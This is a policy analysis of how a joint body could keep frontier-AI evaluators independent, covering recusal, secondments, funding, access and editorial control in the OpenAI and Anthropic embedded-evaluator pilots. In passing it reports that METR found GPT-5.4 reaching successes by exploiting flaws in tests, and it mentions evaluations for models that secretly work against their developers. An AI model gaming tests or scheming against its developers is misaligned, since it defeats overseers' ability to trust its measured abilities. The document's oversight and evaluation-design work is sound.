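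| A public position on AI | Disclosure | Recuse her if she has already announced a conclusion about the case |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and probably the one organisations trust too much. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. An evaluator who has declared her shares might also feel that she has done her duty and worry less about being fair. The experiment involved coins and lasted minutes, so it is limited evidence about evaluators, but it is a reason to combine disclosure with limits on what the person does.

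Existing evaluators have chosen different mixes of rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, says it applies the standard by disclosing who funded each assessment, refusing any funding that depends on the results, and keeping developers from having organisational or financial control over its work. It also discloses other potential conflicts. These provisions deal mostly with the evaluating organisation. A reader would learn from the disclosures that a developer had paid for a test, but the provisions do not by themselves remove a tester who owns the developer's shares.

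Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires anyone whom the organisation considers to have a financial interest in a company to step out of that company's evaluation. Apollo also turns down miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The recusal rule is easy to understand and causes the organisation little disruption, because the person can still work on evaluations of other companies. As worded, though, it would not cover shares in a competitor of the company being evaluated.

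*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit and disclose any indirect conflicts, such as shares held through a fund. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies, and the paper warns that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. If a long cooling-off period would rule out too many people, recent lab employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task.

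Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that, under this arrangement, a lead auditor with no conflicts might simply put her name to a conflicted subcontractor's work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, since there is evidence from financial auditing that personal signatures improve the work. A joint body could also require the lead to choose the tests and write the conclusions herself, and keep drafts so that somebody can check whether she did.

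Selling shares removes the financial interest, but it is not always possible. Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private companies may find it hard to sell at short notice. Even after a stock market listing such as Anthropic's, insiders usually have to wait some months before they can sell. A sale may also bring a large tax bill. American law lets federal officials postpone the tax when they sell assets to avoid a conflict, but employees of a private body would not get this benefit unless Congress extended it. Some good candidates will refuse to sell, and the body will have to decide whether it needs them enough to accept recusal instead.

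When the body departs from its rules, it should publish the reason. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for any departure from normal auditing practice. Exceptions will sometimes be sensible, for instance when the only available specialist in a dangerous pathogen once advised the company. Secret exceptions are riskier than published ones because staff who know about one will expect others.

### Renewing the declaration

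Staff members' ties change, so a declaration on joining is not enough. Charnock and colleagues describe the American rule for audit firms. Before accepting an engagement, and again every year, a firm must set out in writing any relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence. It must also discuss the possible effects and affirm that it is independent. An AI body could apply the same timetable to each of its staff and also require them to report changes within a few days.

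This matters especially for investigations, which begin without warning. New ties can also form after a declaration is made, as when the spouse of one Hugging Face investigator joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A declaration from July would not have shown that tie, and the investigator would need to file a new declaration before working on OpenAI again.

Long contact with one company can create a conflict of interest even if no money changes hands. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between successive reviews, although each newcomer then has to learn the company's systems. If there are too few evaluators to rotate, colleagues who do not work inside the company could periodically review the findings. A joint body can rotate staff more easily than a small evaluator because it can move them between several developers without losing them.

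### How many people each rule leaves

Suppose, using invented figures, that a joint body could usefully hire any of 300 people worldwide, and that 180 of them hold shares in one of four labs, 45 per lab. If the body bans all shareholders, it can choose from 120 people. If it recuses people only from cases involving the lab they hold shares in, 255 are available for each case.

The difference matters more because most qualified people will not want the job. If one in five would accept, a ban leaves the body with 24 staff, enough for four teams of six. Without the ban, it could hire 60 people and run ten teams. A body that has to test every frontier model within 30 days of release could easily need the six extra teams.

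But of the 255 people available for a case, 135 own shares in one of the company's competitors. A panel of three drawn at random would include at least one of them about 90% of the time and a majority of them about 54% of the time. A critical finding might raise the value of their shares by sending customers to their lab. It might also lower that value if investors became nervous about AI or governments imposed stricter rules on every lab. The body therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that people with shares in a competitor are always too harsh.

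Elon Musk's plan for rival companies to test one another's models would give every tester a conflict of interest. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Including more companies might stop one rival from dominating the result, but every tester would still have a stake in it.

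The body could recuse people from cases involving any company that competes with their own. But with four labs that all compete, this reduces the pool to 120, just as the blanket ban does.

A better solution is to reserve the most influential work for people without shares in any lab. In the example, 24 of the 60 staff own no shares, so each of the ten teams could have two of them. One would choose the tests and lead the team, and the other would check the conclusions. The remaining members could own shares in a competitor, and would run tests and collect evidence under the lead's direction. This is stricter than the rule in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which lets a lead auditor own shares in a competitor if she discloses any indirect conflict, but both rules match the restriction to the role.

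Persuading people to sell their shares would help even more. If half of the 180 shareholders sold, the number of people without shares would rise from 120 to 210. The body might gain more by helping recruits with the tax and legal costs of selling than by writing more elaborate recusal rules.

Case-by-case recusal also fails when the body sets rules for every lab. A decision about how hard the tests should be affects all four labs, so all 180 shareholders have an interest in it, whichever lab's shares they own. Most of the planned Standards Authority's reported functions involve decisions of this kind. Shareholders could advise and comment on them, but the people who vote should not own shares in any of the labs.

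Narrow recusal rules make a new body easier to accept, but they leave room for members to trade favorable votes. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* describes a proposed panel inside Google to review government contracts. To reduce opposition, its designer gave the cloud division, which wanted the contracts, two of the seven seats and recused staff only from their own deals. A member from the cloud division could still vote on a colleague's deal, knowing that the colleague might soon vote on hers. Competitors on a joint AI body could likewise go easy on each other.

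### Political and ideological commitments

Divestment and cooling-off periods cannot remove conflicts that come from a person's beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues say that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. They leave the remedy to further research.

A crude rule, such as excluding everyone who signed the July letter calling for slower AI development, would do more harm than good. It would rule out more than a thousand lab employees but still admit people who hadn't signed, including some with equally strong opposing views. Asking about political beliefs can also be unlawful, or at least unwise, for an employer. California, for example, forbids employers to control their employees' political activities.

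The body can ask about public acts, such as paid work for a campaign, a senior post in a political party, testimony for or against an AI law, and public statements about the company or incident under review, without asking about private beliefs. Most of these would require only disclosure. Recusal makes sense when someone has already taken a position on the question she would have to decide. For example, a researcher who has written that advanced AI is dangerous can test a company's safeguards, but someone else should test them if she has also written that those safeguards are a sham.

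Evaluators can reduce the effect of their opinions by writing down before the test what result would change their minds. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator record the question, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion before testing begins, and justify any later changes. This would make it harder for a pessimist to keep adding tests until one fails, or for an optimist to dismiss a failure as unrealistic. Recording these things does little if everyone involved shares an assumption and so never thinks of the test that would challenge it. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology about such a "monoculture". The remedy is to recruit from other fields, since declaration forms can't correct a shared assumption.

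Officials may also favor developers from their own country out of loyalty. A body run by several governments could recuse them from cases about those developers. But if most frontier developers are American, this would keep American officials out of most of the work, and they are among the people who know the systems best. It would be more practical to pair each American official with one from another country and require both to sign the result.

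### Independence in American law

Recent American laws and bills, several of which Kalkar and colleagues summarise, differ considerably in what they demand on independence, so it is hard for a joint body to borrow a ready-made definition from them. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, lets an organisation seek official designation as a verifier by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Designation is voluntary, and developers do not have to use a designated verifier. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The public register makes it easier to find out who is doing audits, but registration does not in itself test an auditor's independence.

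Illinois's SB 315 is more specific. It requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Financial independence clearly concerns shares and fees. It is much less clear whether it also covers a spouse's job, an informal promise of employment or a strong opinion stated publicly, so a body that copied the phrase would need its own rules for those.

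The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. OpenAI supports the Act, according to Rubio-Licht. Much of the protection in a licensing system depends on the licence's conditions and on how willing the department is to withdraw it. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence for organisations independent of the AI industry and allow the state to revoke it if their independence were compromised.

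Ohio's phrase "the AI industry" may be the broadest of these tests. If officials applied it to each employee's shares, it would work like the blanket ban in the example. Under Illinois's test, a jointly run body that wanted to carry out the audits itself would have to do more than recuse employees who own shares, because the companies it audited would also be funding it. It would probably have to leave the audits to others and only set standards.

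### How the nuclear industry borrows its inspectors

Secondees have closer ties to a company than almost anyone else on the staff, because they expect to return to it. The American nuclear industry has nevertheless relied on them for more than four decades. Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Its teams visit each American nuclear plant roughly every two years. The teams combine permanent staff, employees on loan from utilities (usually for 18 months to two years), and peer reviewers who join for a single visit. The peer reviewers inspect only other companies' plants.

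Borrowing staff from utilities gives INPO access to people who have recently run a reactor and can tell when a control room only looks orderly. It also helps the utilities, since the staff bring back good ideas from other plants. Visiting engineers have reason to be candid, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against every plant.

INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the problems continued. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a severe criticism of its management, and senior executives left. Using borrowed staff had not stopped INPO from seeing the problems, but INPO lacked the regulator's power to make the company act.

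Borrowing staff was easier for INPO than it would be for a joint AI body, for two reasons. For much of INPO's history, American utilities sold electricity in separate territories and seldom competed for the same customers, whereas AI developers compete directly, often for the same customers and staff. INPO was also meant to spread better practices, including maintenance procedures that borrowed engineers took back to their utilities. If an OpenAI employee on loan to a joint body returned with Anthropic's method for training a model, Anthropic would regard it as theft. A joint AI body can copy INPO's mixture of permanent and borrowed staff, but it needs much stricter control of information.

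### Terms for a loan

A loan of 12 to 18 months would probably suit an AI body better than INPO's usual term. A new evaluator may need a few months to learn the body's tools and procedures, so a six-month loan would waste much of her time. But her knowledge of her own lab goes out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading labs, or about six releases a year. General skill at testing models lasts longer. A secondee who wants to stay could apply for a permanent post.

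The body should pay secondees' salaries during the loan, even if it does so by reimbursing the employer. More importantly, the employer should have no say over their bonuses or performance reviews for that period. Taking away shares that would have vested during the loan would discourage people from coming, so the employer could instead convert them into a fixed sum at the start. Secondees' pay would then no longer depend on the share price, though they would still have to declare any shares they already owned.

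A right to return lets people accept a secondment without risking their careers. The agreement should guarantee secondees a post at the same grade and pay, and bar the employer from asking what they did at the body. It should also leave them free to go elsewhere, since secondees who must return have more reason to please their employer. After the OpenAI dismissals, a promise of the old job will mean little to lab staff if the company can dismiss them a month after they return.

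No single company should supply too many of the secondees. Limiting each company's secondees to a fifth of the technical staff, for example, would let the body keep working if one company recalled its people during a dispute. Loans should also begin at different times, so that the body does not lose all its secondees' experience at once.

### The leak of inspection plans to KPMG

The leak from the PCAOB to KPMG showed how valuable inspection plans can be to the firms being inspected. KPMG had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential material with him, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine that year. A second PCAOB employee passed on information while seeking a job at KPMG, and then joined the firm. A third stayed at the PCAOB and leaked inspection plans for the next two years, also hoping for a job.

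KPMG partners used the 2016 list to secretly review the audits that inspectors had selected and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. The inspections then measured how well KPMG could prepare a few chosen audits and were much less informative about its ordinary work. The scheme ended in 2017, when someone inside the firm reported it. KPMG informed the authorities and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to settle charges over the leak and over staff cheating on training tests.

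A cooling-off period would have prevented part of this. If the first employee had had to wait a year before joining KPMG, his list would have been out of date. But the third employee was still working for the PCAOB, so a cooling-off period would not have stopped him. The body also needs to control who can see sensitive plans and require staff to report job talks when they begin. It can make a leak less useful by choosing what to inspect as late as possible.

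For an AI body, secret test questions are the nearest equivalent of the inspection list. Secondees should therefore not see the final questions if their own lab will later face the same ones, even when the questions are being used to test another company's model. They could still help write practice questions and build the software that runs the tests.

The body can also look for signs of a leak. SecureBio keeps some test questions to itself and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on questions that others have seen. A large gap suggests that a developer may have trained on the known questions. A joint body could check its own staff the same way by giving different groups access to different sets of questions. If one lab's model suddenly did much better on the set that its former secondee had seen, the body would have a reason to investigate. The gap alone would not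 prove a leak, since one set might suit the model better.

### Information barriers and closed tasks

Barriers have to protect companies' secrets while letting evaluators do their work. Brundage and colleagues describe the "clean teams" used in company mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. A joint body could form a separate team for each developer, with access only to that developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues list further controls for evaluators who work inside a company, including managed devices, activity logs and limits on copies taken off site. They warn that giving the developer too much control over evaluators' notes could weaken the assessment or its credibility. A joint body's independent managers should hold the notes and logs, so that a company cannot use a security check to find out what its evaluators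 think.

The same barriers have to stay in place after the loan ends. A secondee who has seen a competitor's unreleased model should not go straight back to building a competing product. She could spend six months on work that the information wouldn't help with, such as research on older models, while her employer pays her normal salary. With a release every two months, about three new models would have come out by then. A longer restriction would protect more secrets but make loans much less attractive to both sides.

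Secondees should never test their own employer's models, investigate its incidents, or decide whether a direct competitor has passed an evaluation. They should also have no vote on which companies the body examines. They can still train permanent staff, repair weak test methods, explain how labs usually keep their logs, and collect evidence on other companies under a neutral lead.

If an investigation needs more help from the company's own staff than these rules allow, those staff should give evidence as witnesses or technical advisers while still employed by the company, rather than join the body temporarily. Readers of their evidence will then know whom they work for.

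## Paying, assigning and protecting evaluators

An evaluator with no shares in an AI company, no friends there and no wish to work for it can still give it a misleadingly good report. The company may have picked her because she is lenient. It may also be able to stop her pay, keep evidence from her or edit what she writes. Rules on personal conflicts of interest do little about this because they cover her ties to the company but not the terms of her work. A joint body therefore has to remove or at least limit these powers.

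### Who picks the evaluator

A company can get a biased result from honest evaluators by choosing among them. Suppose five honest evaluators score a model's danger from 0 to 100. Some are stricter than others, and their biases follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. If a neutral office draws one of them at random, the expected bias is zero. If the company picks the most lenient, the score will be about 12 points too low on average. If the company can only veto one evaluator, and it strikes out the strictest before the office draws from the other four, the score will still be about 3 points too low on average.

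These figures are invented and are based on the company knowing which evaluators are strict. It can usually find out by reading their earlier reports. The obvious remedy is to let someone without a stake choose the evaluator, and the best evidence for this comes from pollution auditing in India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

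Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurement. In the ordinary market, many plants paid less than the cost of a proper audit, so they were probably buying little more than a certificate. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the readings. The auditors knew about these back-checks but could not predict which readings they would cover. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

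Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules during the same period reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

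In response, the plants cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. The reduction was modest, but the regulator had not lowered any limits or raised any fines. Plants apparently cleaned up because a truthful report made them more likely to face a penalty.

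The experiment has two limits as a guide for AI. The treated plants got all the new rules together, so it is hard to separate the effect of random assignment from that of the fees or the back-checks. Also, the auditors in Gujarat often made up numbers, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. If the bias in AI evaluation is subtler, better rules would probably produce a smaller improvement that is harder to detect.

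### What a joint AI body could copy

The central pool and the fixed fee would be the easiest parts to copy. The body would pay a published rate for each assessment, and the company would not negotiate with the evaluator.

Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. One who specialises in pathogens can't replace one who tests whether models deceive people. If the body has ten evaluators, perhaps three can test for deception, and one of those may have a conflict of interest with the company, which leaves two to draw from. The company still can't choose its evaluator, but it could guess who will be drawn, so the body should make the draw as late as it can. Companies would also have to agree to accept the result as a condition of membership, though they could still leave a voluntary body, whereas a plant in Gujarat could not refuse an audit that the state required.

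Back-checks are also less informative when there are few assessments. Four labs that each release six models a year would need 24 assessments. If the body repeated a fifth of them, it would do about five back-checks a year. With five evaluators, that is about one each, which is weak evidence of anyone's accuracy. The body would do better to repeat a small part of every assessment, for example by rerunning a tenth of the test problems and rereading a sample of the logs.

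Paying evaluators for accuracy works only if the second measurement is reliable. A technician can measure a chimney again, and a program can rerun an automatically scored test, but a judgement about whether a model cheated is harder to check reliably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR first estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it can usually complete, at about 13 hours of human working time. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the results and threw out successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. A back-checker who skipped that review would have marked the more careful estimate as wrong. Where evaluators use this much judgement, paying them to agree with a back-check would encourage them to guess what the back-checker will conclude.

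### Who pays

Companies already pay some of their evaluators directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to avoid criticising the company. If the next contract is worth $2 million and a critical report would cut the chance of getting it from 90% to 60%, the report would cost the evaluator an expected $600,000, even though the fee for the current job stays the same.

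A levy on members removes this incentive if the evaluator's next assignment is chosen by lot. The 24 assessments above would cost $48 million a year at $2 million each, or $12 million for each of four companies. The companies could still pressure the whole body by threatening to leave. A reserve of $24 million would replace one departing member's payments for two years. If the levy were proportional to revenue and one company paid half the total, the same reserve would replace that company's payments for only one year. So the charter should cap each member's share and require members to commit to several years of payments in advance.

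The body could also charge organizations other than the companies it tests. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors in the United States, gets most of its money from a fee on listed companies and brokers, and relatively little from the accounting firms it inspects. An AI body might similarly charge banks, hospitals and other large users of AI models, which benefit from honest testing. But Congress made the PCAOB's fee compulsory, and large users would have little reason to pay a voluntary fee if they could read the reports for free.

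Philanthropic funding avoids reliance on company money, but donors have their own opinions about AI and can lose interest. A government can spend more than most donors and can pay for secure facilities, but it can also cut the budget after an embarrassing finding or be lenient with a developer it regards as a national asset. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessment cannot grow to the necessary scale without a clear economic model, but it does not choose one. For a joint body, a levy fixed in advance is probably best, with a second funder whose interests differ from the companies', as at the Health Effects Institute.

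Running long tests on a frontier model can be expensive, and the company that built the model is usually the cheapest source of computing. In a 2025 post, OpenAI counts computing credits as a form of compensation. Free credits are less visible than a fee, so an evaluator who would refuse a fee may accept them, even though they serve much the same purpose.

### METR's funding

METR shows how far an evaluator can go in refusing company money. Donations provide most of its income, according to its account of its finances in November 2026. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help in assessing the risk of losing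 control of AI.

METR also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This rules out some likely donors, since many of these employees worry about AI risk and some have become rich from their shares. The rule prevents a company from passing money through its staff, and it means METR doesn't have to judge the work of its own donors.

The rule does not cover everyone with a financial interest in the companies. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Nothing suggests that either man has influenced METR's findings, and having many donors makes it easier to do without any one of them. But a joint body that copied METR's rule should probably extend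 it to large investors, or at least publish how much of its budget comes from them.

Free tokens are the larger gap. Companies charge for the use of their models by the token, a small piece of text, and METR says it receives significant free tokens from them. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the gift supports more than tests of the donor's own model. If a company stopped providing them, METR would have to pay more or do less research. A joint body could avoid this by buying computing with its own pooled funds, or by requiring each member to supply a fixed amount in advance that the member could not take back after a bad report.

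METR would still depend on AI companies for access even if it paid for every token it used. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but it has no legal right to test their unreleased models. In a joint body, the charter would require companies to provide access, and they would have no say in which evaluators were assigned to them.

### Five conditions, and what the companies have said

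Evaluators set out their own terms on 18 September 2026, less than a week after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks for at least the following:

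1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company should take in several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter, and to publish after a time-limited redaction process.
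4. Companies should not retaliate over reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, whether by suing or by cutting off funds.
5. Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, apart from the private data of customers and other third parties.

The signatories include people who work at METR and Transluce, two non-profit evaluators that would benefit from these terms. Many others, such as Hinton, have no obvious commercial reason to sign. But the letter is a negotiating position and includes no cost estimates for its demands.

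OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists clearly defined claims agreed in advance, transparent methods, competent and independent evaluators, and responsible publication. Access would be proportionate and subject to legal, security and intellectual-property limits. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that companies would also get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

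The Frontier Model Forum's position is older and more cautious. Its 2025 report says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, and that assessors should receive only the information they need. It supports independence of judgement, but also says a company's own staff can do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that normally run the tests. The report does not cover editorial control, access to the board or retaliation. Since the Forum represents companies with different practices, it may have avoided terms on which they disagreed.

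All three agree that evaluators need technical expertise and must protect genuine secrets, but they differ on access. The letter gives evaluators everything a senior employee could see unless the company justifies an exception, while the Forum's report gives them very little unless they justify needing more.

### The contracts announced since October

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic also reached an agreement with METR that month. On 16 November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports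 which of the four OpenAI is paying.

| Company and evaluator | Who pays for the work | Main public terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's |
| Anthropic and METR | METR, which refuses company money | Access close to an employee's, except for categories such as model architectures |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, two public reports, and redactions at OpenAI's request |
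| OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |
| OpenAI and METR | METR, which may accept computing credits | The first assessment covers one large training run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Six weeks on site, with no public results on internal-only models |

Accenture does not seem to meet the letter's first condition. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each now expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people who run the joint business might not welcome a harsh report from their colleagues. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic accepts that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled. Anthropic was also discussing pilots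 with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's, since it will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such a sum is some evidence of independence, but a company that might receive another offer has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Goodfire's work may well be valuable, but a joint body should count it as help for OpenAI's safety staff and get independent assessment elsewhere.

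OpenAI's four evaluators bring different expertise, as requested in the letter, but they also answer different questions. Apollo looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers, while Transluce reviews OpenAI's own tests. None repeats another's work, so readers will not learn whether two evaluators would have reached the same conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum's report argues convincingly that results deserve more confidence when independent evaluators reach similar ones by different methods. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

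### Control of access

Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will not have it. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, selected tests, and a large number of transcripts. They can also request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

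Apollo can see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and questions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. The promise is useful, but Apollo can't easily tell whether a refusal on grounds of intellectual property is honest without seeing what OpenAI withheld.

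The most contested restriction is on contact with staff. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be told before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

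The company has a case for some limits, since an evaluator with an employee's access is one more person a spy could target, and Slack contains a lot that has nothing to do with safety. But an employee with something to report is unlikely to approach Apollo if her employer will hear of it, especially after the dismissals in October. Mikita Balesni, one of the three people OpenAI dismissed, wrote that he had asked colleagues why they were haggling with evaluators over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more, and that nobody had a good answer.

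Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concluded that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what evaluators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the criticism is based on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published.

A joint body could remedy this with a charter that lists the models, records and staff its evaluators can access by default. If a company refuses a request, a neutral official with the right security clearance should review the material and decide whether the company's reason is valid. Judges do something similar when they read a document in private before ruling on whether it should stay secret. The body could also copy Transluce, which plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. When a refusal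 leaves a safety claim untested, evaluators should report the claim as unsupported, so that a company cannot gain by withholding evidence.

The same official should approve the evaluators. OpenAI reviews each member of Transluce's team for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are sensible grounds, but the company being assessed should not judge an evaluator's conflicts, because it could cite one to remove somebody it finds too persistent.

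### Control of the report

OpenAI's position on editing has moved in the evaluators' favour. In a 2025 post, it said that it reviewed and approved outside publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The sample contract terms in the post required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. They also treated work based on unreleased models, and the terms of the agreement itself, as confidential. Several evaluators, including METR and Apollo, published reports under such arrangements. But a company that approves a report for accuracy can dispute its conclusions before publication.

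Transluce's 2026 agreement leaves Transluce with editorial control, and Transluce has been free to describe the terms publicly. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can ask for redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The letter would allow far less, restricting redactions to critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI's wording would let the company object to most of the evidence in a report. Transluce can still say when redactions have affected its conclusions.

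The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more. A company may keep a model internal because it behaves badly, and its staff may still use it. The public would then learn least about the models that most need outside scrutiny. OpenAI can reasonably argue that such results would reveal its plans to competitors. Delaying publication by, say, six months would address much of that concern without hiding the results permanently.

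Apollo has separately agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects readers from rumours, but if an employee describes a meeting that left no record, OpenAI can keep the account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined, which should discourage this. Apollo also has a general policy of refusing work that would misrepresent its results, so it could in principle withdraw if the cuts went too far.

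The letter, OpenAI and the evaluators in its pilots all accept that a company should see a draft and be able to protect real secrets. They still disagree about which grounds for cuts are valid, how long the company can take and who settles disputes. In a joint body, the company could have 14 days to request cuts on grounds listed in the charter, and a neutral officer would rule on each request. The published report would mark every cut and indicate whether it weakened a conclusion.

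OpenAI's wish for time to fix problems before they are made public makes sense for some findings. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly, because the description would help attackers. A finding that a company ignored its own test results would not help attackers, so the body would have little reason to hold it back.

### Access to the board

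An evaluator may need to reach a company's directors if the company's executives are the problem. The letter asks for prompt, unfiltered communication with the board. OpenAI has partly provided for this. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive full, unredacted reports and can talk to the evaluators directly. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company, and can then take it to executives and the committee. If that is not enough, it can also approach the committee directly.

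This is probably the best feature of the pilots, because directors will learn about evidence that the public cannot see. Its value still depends on how they use that evidence, since their duty is to oversee the company and they will not necessarily publish a finding that embarrasses it. A joint body could require every member to name an independent director who receives its reports in full, and could let evaluators contact that director without going through a manager. Because telling a company's board is a poor substitute for telling the people its models might harm, the joint body should also keep the power to publish.

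### Protection from retaliation

The letter and the companies are furthest apart on retaliation. The letter asks for reasonable protection against lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the results, which covers the fee for the current job. Transluce's summary of its agreement contains no promise about lawsuits or future access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disputes, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but none of its headings mentions retaliation.

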